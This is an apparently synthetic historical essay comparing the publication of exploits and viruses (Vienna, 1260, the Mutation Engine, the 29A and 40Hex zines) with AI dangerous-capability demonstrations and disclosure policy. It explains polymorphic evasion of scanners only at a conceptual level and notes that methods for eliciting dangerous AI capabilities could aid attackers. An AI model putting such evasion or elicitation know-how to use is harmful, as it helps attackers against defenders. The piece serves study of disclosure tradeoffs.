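# Published Exploits and Dangerous Capability Demonstrations: What Virus Writers and Hobbyist Hackers Teach AI Evaluators

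## What a demonstration is and why people argue over publishing one

A proof of concept (PoC) is code written to show that an attack on a computer system is possible. Hobbyists have published such code since the 1980s. The early examples were viruses that circulated on disks and in electronic magazines, and later ones appeared on mailing lists and in code repositories. Artificial intelligence companies and the outside groups that test their models now publish something similar when they report that a model can break into a network or help with dangerous work in biology. People disagree about whether proving in public that a new attack works helps attackers or defenders more.

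Attackers may learn a new method from a published demonstration, and defenders may learn of a weakness in time to fix it. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much the author releases and partly on facts the author does not control, such as whether criminals already knew the method and whether anyone can fix the weakness.

### Viruses, worms, vulnerabilities and exploits

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs or files and travels when people share them. A worm moves from machine to machine over a network by itself. Neither has to do damage, and many hobbyist viruses did little except copy themselves. A virus needs only a person to run an infected file, but a worm usually gets in through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is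 a software update that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability is a zero-day if no patch exists when it becomes public or when attackers first use it.

Master-key locks are an everyday parallel. In many apartment buildings and hotels, each key opens one door and a master key opens them all. In 2003 a computer security researcher, Matt Blaze, published a way to work out the master key from one ordinary key. Here the weakness in the lock system is the vulnerability, Blaze's procedure is the exploit, and new locks on every door would be the patch. A burglar who used the procedure before a remedy existed would be using a zero-day. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recall that locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. Publishing such methods was normal in his field but not in theirs.

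Weaponising a proof of concept means turning it into something that attackers use against real victims. Security researchers say that an exploit or virus is "in the wild" when it turns up on victims' computers rather than in a laboratory or a collection.

### Four degrees of publication

Someone who has found an attack can publish more or less of it:

- A bare claim: the author announces that the attack exists and gives no way to check.
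- A description of the method: a technical account from which a skilled reader could rebuild the attack, without code.
- Partial or crippled code: a program that shows the flaw is real, for instance by crashing its target, but that an attacker would have to finish.
- A complete working tool: code that carries out the whole attack for anyone who runs it.

Each step lowers the skill a reader needs, and the step to a complete tool lowers it most. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) explained why in *Full Disclosure*. Once a tool exists, anyone can copy it for free and use it without understanding the vulnerability. Security professionals call such users "script kiddies". Schneier thought a finished tool raised the danger by orders of magnitude, though this was a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement.

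Claiming that a flaw exists, without giving details, tells attackers very little. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2019), explains that all complex software contains flaws, so news that someone has reported one in some part of Android hardly narrows the search. But such a claim gives defenders little either, and the vendor (the software's maker) can deny that there is a problem. Schneier gives the example of Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's system for protecting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and said the system was secure, and buyers could only choose whom to trust. Vendors have also dismissed full technical descriptions as theoretical, which is Schneier's main reason for wanting code.

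Companies rank flaws by severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which includes a comparable scale. *Exploit Maturity*, from CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University (the oldest organisation that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities), sets out an older version that graded exploits as unproven, proof of concept, functional or high, with "high" for code that works in every situation or already spreads as a worm. The current version has three grades: nothing reported, public proof of concept, and attacked. These grades describe everything that exists, including tools that criminals built in private, whereas the four degrees above describe only what one author released. The two scales can therefore rate the same attack differently, as when a hobbyist publishes only a description of an attack that a criminal group already runs as a finished product.

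The label on a tool also doesn't determine what it is for. Dan Farmer received abuse for writing SATAN, a program that looks for weaknesses in networks, but by 2001 administrators regarded vulnerability scanners as ordinary equipment.

### Full and coordinated disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing all details of a vulnerability, often with exploit code, whether or not a patch exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's vendor privately first and publishing after a patch or an agreed deadline. Many people used to call much the same practice "responsible disclosure", though CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* uses that name only when the finder sets the timetable and the vendor has to adapt.

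Full disclosure grew out of frustration with secrecy. After CERT opened in 1988, researchers sent it the flaws they found, and it told the vendors and published only when a fix was ready. By Schneier's account, the vendors had no reason to hurry. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some companies threatened researchers who wanted to go public. During the 1990s researchers began posting the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. In a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier argued that this worked for an economic reason. He said a flaw hurts users far more than it hurts the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and acts when the publicity gets bad enough.

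Published code is also useful for testing. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, an essay written from the perspective of someone who builds defences, calls a full proof of concept an optimal test of whether a flaw is still open. Its author admits to lacking the skill to write one even from a detailed description, and says many other developers lack it too. If the code works, the flaw is there, but a failure doesn't rule the flaw out. Defenders can also use published exploits to learn what an attack looks like on a network, so that they can detect it, and study the techniques to make whole classes of attack harder.

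In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), then manager of Microsoft's security response centre, argued against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities. Five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had spread across the world's networks in the previous year, and each used a vulnerability for which somebody had published such instructions. Some even contained the same file names and exploit code as the published material. Culp added that administrators do not need to know how an attack works to install a patch.

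The copied code is good evidence that publication saved the worm writers work. It is weaker evidence that there would have been no worms without publication, and Culp did not claim that. He wrote that worms would remain possible, but that silence would at least keep out novices. He also reported that vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and that few people had installed them. That so few did counts against the hope that published exploits frighten users into updating. Because the patches came first, a capable attacker could also have studied them to find the flaws.

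Brian Martin, a security engineer who worked with an archive of defaced websites, examined eight vulnerabilities from 1999 and 2000 in *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000). He found that defacements tended to rise after someone released exploit code, sometimes after a delay while people struggled with faulty first versions. The editor of the magazine that published the piece added that intruders had got into his own home systems within two hours of one release. Eight hand-picked cases are a small sample, and researchers have since measured the effect across thousands of vulnerabilities. Martin did not conclude that publishing was wrong. Vandals advertise what they do, but hackers with a secret exploit take care to leave no trace, and he reported that such exploits could circulate underground for up to a year, traded like currency. Weld Pond, a hacker replying to the security engineer Marcus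 Ranum, openly accepted that silence would mean fewer script kiddies, but said that attackers who could find or buy their own vulnerabilities would take their place and use them undisturbed for months.

Ranum (2007) was not persuaded by the case for disclosure. In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, he looked back on more than ten years of it and saw a roughly constant rate of vulnerabilities, fame for researchers and a grey market in exploits. But supporters had promised faster fixes as well as better security, and a constant rate of new flaws does not show how fast vendors fix them. The best evidence on speed comes from Google's Project Zero. For over a decade its researchers had let vendors decide when details came out. Many fixes took more than six months and some never arrived. The team then set a fixed deadline of 90 days, after which it publishes whether or not a patch exists, and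 by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 vulnerabilities in time. This is Google's account of its own policy, and vendors had other reasons to improve over those years. Still, it fits Schneier's view that coordinated disclosure works only while vendors face the threat of full disclosure.

Schneier and Culp agreed on more than their tone suggests. Schneier wanted vendors to have a few weeks' notice, and he too thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits. They disagreed mainly about whether demonstration code counts as research, as Schneier thought, or as a weapon, as Culp did. Project Zero argues that its own code typically shows only one part of a chain of exploits, so an attacker would need to do substantial further work to use it, and anyone able to do that work could usually have built an equivalent attack without it. The team concedes that this is less true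 of a complete chain.

Coordinated disclosure gives defenders a head start, but *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this helps only under three conditions. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the vendor must patch it before someone else rediscovers it, and users must update before attackers can work back from the patch to an exploit. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet, and Landolt and colleagues suggest that laboratories restore the head start by giving defenders early access to each new model. Writing for Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the old timetable clearly insufficient because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for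 serious flaws and 45 for others. The shorter deadlines start in 2027, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, finds that the time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably shortened.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at Oxford, tried to give a general account of when publication favours attack or defence. They considered only deliberate misuse and left aside the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh a loss of security.

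Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor is "counterfactual possession", or what attackers would have had anyway. Attackers may discover the same method independently and share it with others. Where this is likely, publication offers little uplift, the term AI evaluators use for what a publication or tool adds to an attacker's existing abilities. Researchers often also argue that another group would soon have published the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe do not count this, because everyone in a field could say it. They want researchers to ask which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it. That seems right for setting a rule, but less right for judging a past case, where we do want to know what would have happened without that particular publication.

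Next they ask whether attackers can absorb and apply the published work. Attackers have to come across the work and understand it. They may also need money, equipment and know-how that the publication does not supply. Some defensive knowledge is also useful for attack, since the design of a detection system can show how to evade it.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a method but not to find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what is released. A complete tool extends the zone down to script kiddies. A deep scientific insight raises the upper limit, so that only the few scientists who could have had the insight themselves are too skilled to be in the zone. Project Zero defends its partial code by claiming, in effect, that hardly anyone is in the zone.

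How much publication helps defenders also depends on what they already knew and whether they can use what they learn. A warning about a technology's one obvious misuse is redundant, but software has many hidden flaws, so a warning about any one of them is useful. The benefit also depends on how many more people will look for a solution once they hear of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can spread. A company can change its website for all users at once, but a solution that requires millions of people to buy something or change their habits will spread slowly, if at all. The greater the possible harm, the more it matters whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

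The case for publishing is strong for software vulnerabilities. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users, though the worms of 2001 show how badly that last step could fail. Someone else might well have found the flaw anyway. The case is weak for the master-key system, since Blaze knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have to change the locks building by building. It is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack.

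Shevlane and Dafoe criticize AI researchers for borrowing conclusions from software security without checking whether the same conditions held in AI. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, out of concern about mass-produced fake news and reviews, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also drew on software security. A team at the University of Washington published the code for Grover, a model for generating fake news, reasoning that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

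But in many AI misuses the "vulnerability" is an ordinary social habit. Criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can fix. Warning the public carries its own risk, because people who learn to distrust fake text may come to distrust true text as well. Detectors are only a partial defence. When the Grover team used one to filter the model's articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect afterwards. Publication may also tell a defender like Facebook little, because its own researchers are the people most likely to have found the insight unaided.

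Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main argument is about harms that work through social life, which are hard to patch. It extends fairly naturally to biology, where some viruses have no vaccine. It applies much less to a model that finds software flaws, because vendors can patch those. The problem there is how little time a vendor has to write the patch and get it installed.

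### Dangerous capability demonstrations

A dangerous capability demonstration is a published test or display showing that an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. Many come from what *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) called "dangerous capability evaluations", tests meant to guide developers' decisions and keep policymakers informed. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says such a test examines what a model can enable a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. This is separate from whether the model behaves as its makers intended, because a perfectly obedient model can still help someone cause harm.

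Like a proof of concept, a demonstration is meant for people who would otherwise call the danger theoretical, and whoever makes one has to choose how much to release. A laboratory can report only that its model passed a threshold, describe the tests, release part of the test material, or make the model available.

Someone who downloads a working exploit can use it, but someone who reads that a model broke into a test network would need that model, or an equally good one, to do the same. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes a clearinghouse to warn defenders before the public hears of a new capability, relies on this distinction. Defenders have time to prepare if malicious actors do not know of the capability, or if they know but cannot get access to a system that has it. Publication tells malicious actors about the capability, but they still lack access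 until someone steals the model or other developers catch up, which more will do as training gets cheaper.

A proof of concept also usually concerns one flaw in one product, which the product's maker can fix, whereas a demonstration concerns a general ability. The laboratory can restrict its own model but not a competitor's. The other defenders depend on the subject: software vendors and cybersecurity agencies for hacking, and health departments and companies that make synthetic DNA for biology.

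The most sensitive part of a demonstration is often the method used to elicit the capability from the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, warns that leaked evaluation methods could help malicious actors elicit those capabilities themselves. Even the result alone may alert attackers to something they had not thought of trying. For such cases, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, recommends that a third party vouch for the evaluation in place of the details. This would have helped Intel's customers decide whom to believe, but without the details, defenders have nothing to test against.

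## The Vienna virus source code and its descendants, 1986 to 1997

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student in California, was among the first people to build a virus to show what one could do. In November 1983 he wrote one for a shared Unix computer. With the administrators' permission, he hid it in a useful program, which he advertised to the other users. He ran the attack five times, and each time the virus gave him full control of the machine within an hour. The administrators then refused to allow any more experiments. In 1984 he tried again on a system with military-style security levels, which stop people with a low clearance from reading secret files. The virus spread from a lower level to a higher one because people with a high clearance could still run programs from lower levels.

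Cohen (1987) described these experiments and concluded that a virus can spread wherever people share programs. If one user shares with a second and the second shares with a third, the virus can reach the third even if the first and third have never dealt with each other. None of the protected systems that other researchers had proposed in print had a rule to stop this.

Cohen published a method and his results, but Ralf Burger, a German programmer, distributed a working virus, called Virdem, on demonstration disks. He showed it to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, in 1986. Virdem infected only programs on floppy disks in the computer's first drive, and it added a guessing game to each one. The user had to guess a number before the program would run, and the range of possible numbers widened with each generation of copies, up to the ninth.

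Burger withheld Virdem's source code, the readable text from which a programmer builds a program, because he thought anyone who had it could make the virus more harmful. Virus Bulletin (1990), a British journal for people who defended against viruses, printed a scathing reply by Jim Bates. Bates had disassembled Virdem, turning the finished program back into readable instructions, and had found it easy to understand and change. He thought the program was almost as dangerous as its source code would have been. Virdem also ruined very large program files, although Burger had said infected programs went on working. By then some of Burger's demonstration disks had turned up in the wild.

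### The printed listing

Burger was less careful with Vienna, a virus someone else had written. His 1987 book *Computer Viruses: A High Tech Disease* included a disassembly of it. Vienna was only 648 bytes long, about as many characters as a hundred words of English. It attached itself to the end of a program file and changed the file's first instructions so that the virus ran before the program did. About one time in eight, it instead overwrote the file's first five bytes, so that running the program restarted the computer.

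The book's listing omitted those five bytes, which removed the deliberate damage but left the code that made copies. Bates pointed out that a reader could easily fill the gap with something more destructive. InterPath, a company run by the anti-virus entrepreneur John McAfee, similarly offered researchers a test virus with its destructive section disconnected but still present. The company admitted in the documentation that a hacker could reconnect it, but argued that such a person "could just as easily write a virus from scratch". That may have been true of a good programmer, but it was not true of a beginner. Fridrik Skulason, Virus Bulletin's technical editor, thought a beginner with a commented listing could produce a new virus in a day or two.

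By July 1990 Bates had collected 17 versions of Vienna that he blamed on the book. At least five showed small differences that arise when people use different assemblers, the programs that turn a source listing into a working program. This is good evidence that several readers had built the virus from a printed or copied listing. Bates also counted a group of shortened versions from Bulgaria, but the evidence for those is much weaker.

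Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian anti-virus researcher who knew many of his country's virus writers, gave a different account of those versions. Two men brought a copy of Vienna to the office of a Bulgarian computer magazine in the late 1980s. It had probably entered the country on pirated software. Local programmers soon obtained copies, took the virus apart, and decided it was sloppily written. They shortened it to 627 bytes, then 435, and eventually 348, and it still did everything the original did. They had a live virus and could disassemble it, so they didn't need Burger's book. Virus Bulletin conceded in April 1990 that nobody could be certain whether T.P., the programmer who wrote the three shortest versions, had used the listing or an existing copy.

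Bates nevertheless wrote that Burger had caused more harm than any individual virus writer, and he wanted governments to make publishing virus source code a crime. An international federation of computing societies had already asked publishers in September 1989 to stop printing virus listings. Seventeen variants do not establish harm on the scale that Bates claimed. Vienna did not conceal itself or stay in memory, and ordinary scanners found it easily. Still, defenders had to spend time analysing each variant and checking that existing products recognised it.

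### 1260 and the limits of scanning

A more important descendant of the listing was the 1260 virus, written by Mark Washburn of Minnesota. Skulason analysed it in Virus Bulletin's March 1990 issue and found the changes that Burger had deliberately made to Vienna, which showed that Washburn had worked from the printed version. Washburn had also added a feature that made most anti-virus programs useless against the virus.

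Scanners of the time searched each file for signatures, sequences of bytes that an analyst had picked out because they appeared in every copy of a virus. A signature had to be long enough that uninfected programs would not contain it by chance. Peter Lammer, writing in Virus Bulletin, put the practical minimum at ten bytes and preferred sixteen.

Virus writers had already made detection harder with encryption. Cascade scrambled most of its own code, using different keys for different files, and carried a short routine that unscrambled the code when the virus ran. The scrambled code changed from copy to copy, but the routine stayed the same, and its roughly thirty bytes were enough for a signature.

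Washburn's virus varied the instructions as well. It mixed meaningless steps into the unscrambling routine at random and sometimes changed the order of the real ones. Every copy did the same job, but the longest sequence shared by all copies was three bytes. Virus researchers later called such viruses polymorphic.

Washburn presented his viruses as research. In August 1991 he announced another on CompuServe, an online service, and said it could take more than a billion forms. Virus Bulletin reported it the following month as yet another "research" virus, with the word in inverted commas. The journal had reason to suspect his motives. In July it had reported that Washburn and Burger had each released an anti-virus package, and it thought neither was much good. Washburn may have sincerely wanted to show that signature scanning was inadequate, which it was, but his own product also stood to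 gain if people lost faith in other scanners.

Defenders could still find 1260 by other means. An infected file had an impossible time stamp, with 62 in the seconds field, and its first instruction pointed to a spot 1,260 bytes before the end. But someone had to devise and program separate tests for each such virus. Lammer called 1260 "the first sizeable nail in the coffin" of software that recognises particular viruses, and he expected more sophisticated viruses to put an end to such software.

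Washburn published his source code too, according to Computer Knowledge's *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, an anti-virus insider's history of the period. It says that other virus writers used his idea rather than his code, and that many scanners still could not cope with it two years later. The claim about his code may not be quite right, because Virus Bulletin's November 1990 issue listed a virus called Casper that used the same encryption routine as 1260.

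Washburn probably brought polymorphic viruses forward by months rather than many years, though it is hard to be sure. The same issue described four Bulgarian viruses that also prevented the use of signatures, but by changing the instructions themselves instead of padding them out. They might have been an independent discovery, or they might have followed from 1260, which was circulating among Bulgarian virus writers by early 1991. Everything in Cascade except the unscrambling routine could already vary, so varying the routine was a fairly natural next step.

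### The Virus eXchange board and the Mutation Engine

Burger had reached his readers through a publisher. In about 1990 a computer science student in Sofia began distributing viruses from his home, on a dial-up bulletin board he called Virus eXchange. Anyone could download its anti-virus programs, but a caller who wanted the viruses had to upload a new one first. In return the caller got the whole collection of about 300 viruses. Callers were not asked who they were or why they wanted the viruses, and users signed in under names such as George Bush and Saddam Hussein.

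The board's collection was so large that writing a new virus was often easier than finding one it lacked. A Sofia programmer whom Bontchev called W.T. said he wrote two viruses partly to get access to the board. The board also spread viruses around the world. Somebody uploaded DataLock, a virus written in California, and a few weeks later it turned up at the Technical University of Sofia. The board also offered source code for at least 30 viruses, which Bontchev thought was more dangerous than the live viruses. Existing products could detect most of the live viruses, but people could use the source code to make new ones. Similar boards soon opened in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries.

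Some Bulgarian viruses got out without anyone publishing them. T.P. shared his computer with several other people, who did not take his warnings seriously and carried his viruses away on their disks. A virus writer in Plovdiv said he never released his work, but at least two of his viruses escaped, and one caused a large epidemic in Bulgaria. He then gave all his viruses to anti-virus researchers in case more escaped. Unlike an ordinary exploit, which does nothing until someone uses it, a virus can spread from the test machine by accident.

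The board's most notorious user called himself Dark Avenger. His first virus damaged small parts of the disk at random, so gradually that by the time a victim noticed, the backups were probably damaged too. Early in 1992 he released the Mutation Engine, a module that programmers could build into a virus to generate a different unscrambling routine for each infection. He posted it on several bulletin boards with instructions and a telephone number for technical support. In an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, he admitted that the engine was far from perfect but thought it "good enough to show the idea".

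Washburn had shown that a polymorphic virus was possible, but anyone who wanted to write one still had to understand how it worked. A programmer using the Mutation Engine only had to know how to write an ordinary virus and follow the instructions. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the engine extended the Goldilocks zone down to people who could not have designed a polymorphic virus themselves.

A few anti-virus researchers worked out the engine quickly, but most products did not detect it reliably. Ször and Ferrie's *Hunting For Metamorphic* describes tests by Bontchev in which most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10 per cent. If the owner replaced only the files the scanner had found, the virus could spread again from the ones it had missed. Eventually it might infect every program on the machine in forms the scanner could not detect. Some researchers responded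 with a free program that recognised the engine's output. They restricted its source code and their detailed analysis because they feared that virus writers would misuse them.

The engine did not lead to many successful polymorphic viruses. Ször and Ferrie, of the anti-virus company Symantec, found surprisingly few efficient engines of this kind that other virus writers could use, and many polymorphic viruses were too buggy to get into the wild.

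### Bontchev's two claims

In 1991, before the Mutation Engine appeared, Bontchev called the publishing of virus source code "the most dangerous thing in this field". His main examples were Vienna, Jerusalem, Cascade and Amstrad, all of which had public source code. He estimated that their variants, more than a hundred in total, made up about 20 per cent of all known viruses. Yet he ranked easy access to information as the least important cause of virus writing in Bulgaria, below causes such as the large number of skilled programmers with nothing useful to do, widespread software piracy, and the lack of any law against writing or spreading viruses.

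These claims can both be true, because one is about how many viruses existed and the other is about why people in one country began writing them. Bulgaria had trained many programmers to break the copy protection on Western software, and people with that skill could also take a virus apart without its source code. Bontchev's evidence was that original Bulgarian viruses outnumbered variants of older ones. Published source code helped people who could not invent their own viruses, and Bontchev gave the example of an Italian who called himself Cracker Jack and altered known viruses instead. Cracker Jack used the Sofia board, and an Italian school reported infections by viruses that someone had made from source code available on that board.

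Just knowing that a kind of virus was possible could be enough for the best programmers to write one. Bontchev once told a friend that infecting one common type of program file seemed much harder than infecting the type that Vienna attacked. The friend took this as a challenge and soon wrote a virus that infected the harder type. The friend then lost interest in viruses but gave out his source code. Few people modified it at first, so public source code did not always lead to many variants.

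The 20 per cent estimate covers variants of four viruses, and people could make variants without the source, so it does not measure how many viruses publication caused. The Bulgarians who shortened Vienna worked from a live copy, and somebody created the Payday virus by changing a single bit of an older one. Publication probably increased the number of variants, but we cannot tell from Bontchev's figures by how much.

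The number of viruses is also a poor measure of how many computers they infected. Virus Bulletin knew of about 250 variants in late 1990, but only forty or so were causing genuine infections. Bontchev listed eight of the more than 160 Bulgarian viruses as relatively widespread in the West. Dark Avenger had written six of them, and T.P. was responsible for the other two. McAfee attributed about 10 per cent of American infections to Bulgarian viruses, usually Dark Avenger's first. That virus, the most damaging of the Bulgarian ones, was original work and owed little to published source code. The source code seems to have increased the workload of anti-virus companies more than the number of infected machines.

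Bontchev expected the code on the Sofia board to produce thousands of new variants within a year. *Computer Virus–Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) put the total at more than 10,000 viruses by November 1996 for DOS, then the main PC operating system. Bontchev was right that there would be thousands, though the total doesn't show how many came from published code.

### Generic decryption

An encrypted virus has to unscramble itself before it can run. Skulason had pointed out this weakness in November 1990, but anti-virus companies could not use it against polymorphic viruses in general until several years later. In the meantime they wrote a separate detection program for each difficult virus. Nachenberg, an engineer at Symantec, explained that each program took a trained analyst days or months to write, slowed the scanner, and often produced false alarms, because an unscrambling routine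 could look much like part of a legitimate program.

The general solution was generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspect file in a simulated computer, software that imitates a processor and its memory, so the file can't affect the real machine. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the unscrambling routine runs first and reveals the body of the virus. That body is the same in every copy, so the scanner can search the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. This works no matter how many forms the unscrambling routine can take, because the virus decrypts itself.

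The hardest part is deciding when to stop running a file. A scanner that ran every file for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but it would be far too slow for ordinary use because most files are clean. If the scanner stops too early, it can miss a virus that starts with a long series of meaningless steps. Nachenberg compared this to the halting problem. Alan Turing had proved that no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish. Companies had to use rules of thumb, and in 1997 they still did not agree on the best ones.

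Nachenberg wrote in January 1997 that several companies had adopted generic decryption over the previous two years. That dates its spread to about 1995, five years after 1260 and three years after the Mutation Engine. Virus Bulletin's September 1995 editorial supports this date, remarking that a new polymorphic virus no longer forced manufacturers to redesign their products. A virus writer might spend weeks or months building an elaborate engine, but with generic decryption an analyst could add detection for it in minutes or hours.

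Washburn's demonstration came two years before the Mutation Engine, but the scanners' failures in 1992 suggest that many companies made little use of the warning. Polymorphic viruses were a small minority, and Nachenberg wrote that many companies could not spare engineers to analyse them. The engines that followed seem to have done more to force a change. Ször and Ferrie credit them with making scanners stronger, though they add that some products did not survive the period. But defenders mostly needed this protection because hobbyists had published polymorphic viruses. Washburn had exposed a real weakness in scanners, which someone else would probably have found. Virus writers could use it from the start, while the industry needed several years to fix it.

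Nachenberg also warned that generic decryption would miss some viruses. For example, a virus written for an older processor might not run properly in the simulation. By 2000 virus writers had produced viruses that rewrote their whole body with each infection, which left no constant code for a scanner to find, even in memory.

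## The 29A group, virus-writing magazines and the first mobile phone worm

*Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995) tells the story of the man later known as Hellraiser, who founded the best-known American virus magazine. In late 1990, as a college student in New York, he found the Jerusalem virus on his computer. He had painted graffiti as a teenager, and he was impressed by how far the virus had travelled. He could not afford to telephone the virus board in Sofia, so he studied his own copy for weeks, changed a few characters to his graffiti name, and infected as many machines as he could. Antivirus companies soon listed his version as a new virus.

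### What the magazines printed

Hellraiser started a group called Skism, which published the first issue of 40Hex, an electronic zine, or non-commercial magazine, in March 1991. The title refers to the DOS function that viruses used to write copies of themselves. Issues contained programming lessons, complete virus code, and gossip and insults about other people in the virus scene. The group merged with another to form Phalcon/Skism, and rivals soon had zines of their own. Dibbell, a journalist, thought 40Hex had done more than almost anything else to inspire virus writing in the United States. This was an impression, but the number of bulletin boards devoted to viruses did rise from a handful to perhaps 200 over the same few years.

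The wider hacker world already had Phrack, which has published articles on telephone networks, operating systems and exploits since 1985. Its most famous article, from 1996, taught readers how to exploit a common kind of memory error. Readers still had to find a vulnerable program and write the exploit themselves, whereas 40Hex published code that they could build into a working virus.

VLAD, an Australian group, published a zine in the mid-1990s and wrote Boza, the first virus for Windows 95. Boza's author said he had given it to acquaintances with unusual computers to beta-test and had fixed several bugs before releasing it. The group 29A, whose name is 666 in base 16, grew out of a bulletin board run by a Spanish virus collector known as VirusBuster. According to The Register's *Infamous malware group calls it quits*, 29A's irregular magazine carried virus source code and tutorials, and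 the group put seven issues on its website.

Antivirus researchers read the zines too, including every issue of 40Hex, whose second editor invited some of them to write guest editorials. The zines gave defenders early samples of new techniques, which they would not have had if virus writers had only traded privately.

### Standing in the scene

Virus writers were rewarded mostly by seeing their viruses named and described. Antivirus companies knew this and usually refused to use the names the writers had chosen. In Kaspersky's *10 years since the first smartphone malware* (2014), Aleks Gostev, the Russian antivirus company's chief security expert, recalls a man who sent in altered versions of one worm for a year, asking each time for a separate name, until the company gave him one.

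29A specialised in writing the first virus for a new system, something only one person could do, whereas anybody could alter an existing virus. Its members wrote the first viruses for Windows 2000, 64-bit Windows and Windows CE, which ran on handheld computers. They also wrote Chiton, the first virus to use a Windows feature called Thread Local Storage. Many of these viruses had few potential victims when they appeared, because few people yet used the systems they infected.

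The scene also had a rule, at least in principle, that writing a virus was acceptable but spreading it was not. By 1995 the editors of 40Hex disapproved of people who released viruses. Hellraiser had once released destructive ones, but he came to think it wrong to pollute other people's computers and gave up virus writing.

Most people who accepted the rule thought it still allowed them to put a virus on a public website. They argued that nobody had to download it and that anyone who misused it was responsible for the damage. Sarah Gordon, then at IBM, had interviewed virus writers for years. In *Virus Writers* (1999), she reports these arguments and replies that an author has no control over what other people do with the code. One virus writer told her that people who claimed to write viruses for educational purposes were lying, and that for him it was a hobby he could not explain. Her colleague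 David Chess also distinguished viruses from exploits, saying that publishing an exploit might be a valid last resort when a vendor has ignored a report, but that fixing a bug doesn't make a virus go away.

Some writers were stricter and sent their viruses only to antivirus researchers. Gordon explains that they wanted to show they could write a proof of concept without releasing it to the public. The writer of Spoof, a Microsoft Word virus, told her he had given a copy to no one else. Sending viruses only to researchers was the scene's nearest equivalent to coordinated disclosure, though it still added to the antivirus companies' work.

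The share of known viruses that spread in the wild fell during the 1990s. In October 1993 researchers knew of about 3,200 viruses, of which 71 were in the wild. By May 1999 they knew of about 30,000, of which about 150 were in the wild. But these figures do not show how many authors held their viruses back, because many viruses did not work well enough to spread.

### Gordon's studies of virus writers

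The best evidence about these people comes from *The Generic Virus Writer*, a study Gordon presented in 1994. She sent a questionnaire to 47 virus writers she knew of and posted it on underground bulletin boards in several countries. She received 18 completed questionnaires, while another 43 people refused to fill one in but agreed to talk, and three sent hostile replies. She chose four of these people for detailed case studies: a 16-year-old at school, an 18-year-old student, an employed adult, and a student who had stopped writing viruses. All four had written viruses found in the wild.

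Gordon wanted to know how her subjects reasoned about right and wrong, so she used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage model of moral development. At the lowest stage, people obey rules to avoid punishment. In the middle stages, they care about other people's approval and about keeping society's rules. At the highest, they follow principles they have chosen for themselves. One of her questions was Kohlberg's standard dilemma about a man who, to save his dying wife, steals a drug he cannot afford. Gordon was more interested in her subjects' reasons than in whether they approved of the theft.

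She placed the schoolboy at stage 2 and the student at stage 4, and considered both normal for their ages. She placed the former virus writer at stages 4 and 5 and occasionally 6, which she considered ahead of his age. The adult was at stage 4, which she considered below the norm because he never showed the stage 5 reasoning she found in adults who had not written viruses. She warned that this comparison did not allow any firm conclusion. Her main finding was that virus writers had no single personality and that many were fairly ordinary young people. Several disliked destructive code, and the schoolboy said he felt almost sorry for the people his viruses had infected.

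The study has serious limits. People chose whether to answer, and those willing to discuss their ethics with a researcher may have been more thoughtful than those who refused. Gordon could not check whether everyone who replied had written viruses, and she acknowledged that some might have wanted to mislead her. Her judgement of the schoolboy also seems generous, because she wrote in describing Kohlberg's research that stage 2 was typical of ten-year-olds. Finally, people who reason well about an imaginary theft may still release a virus.

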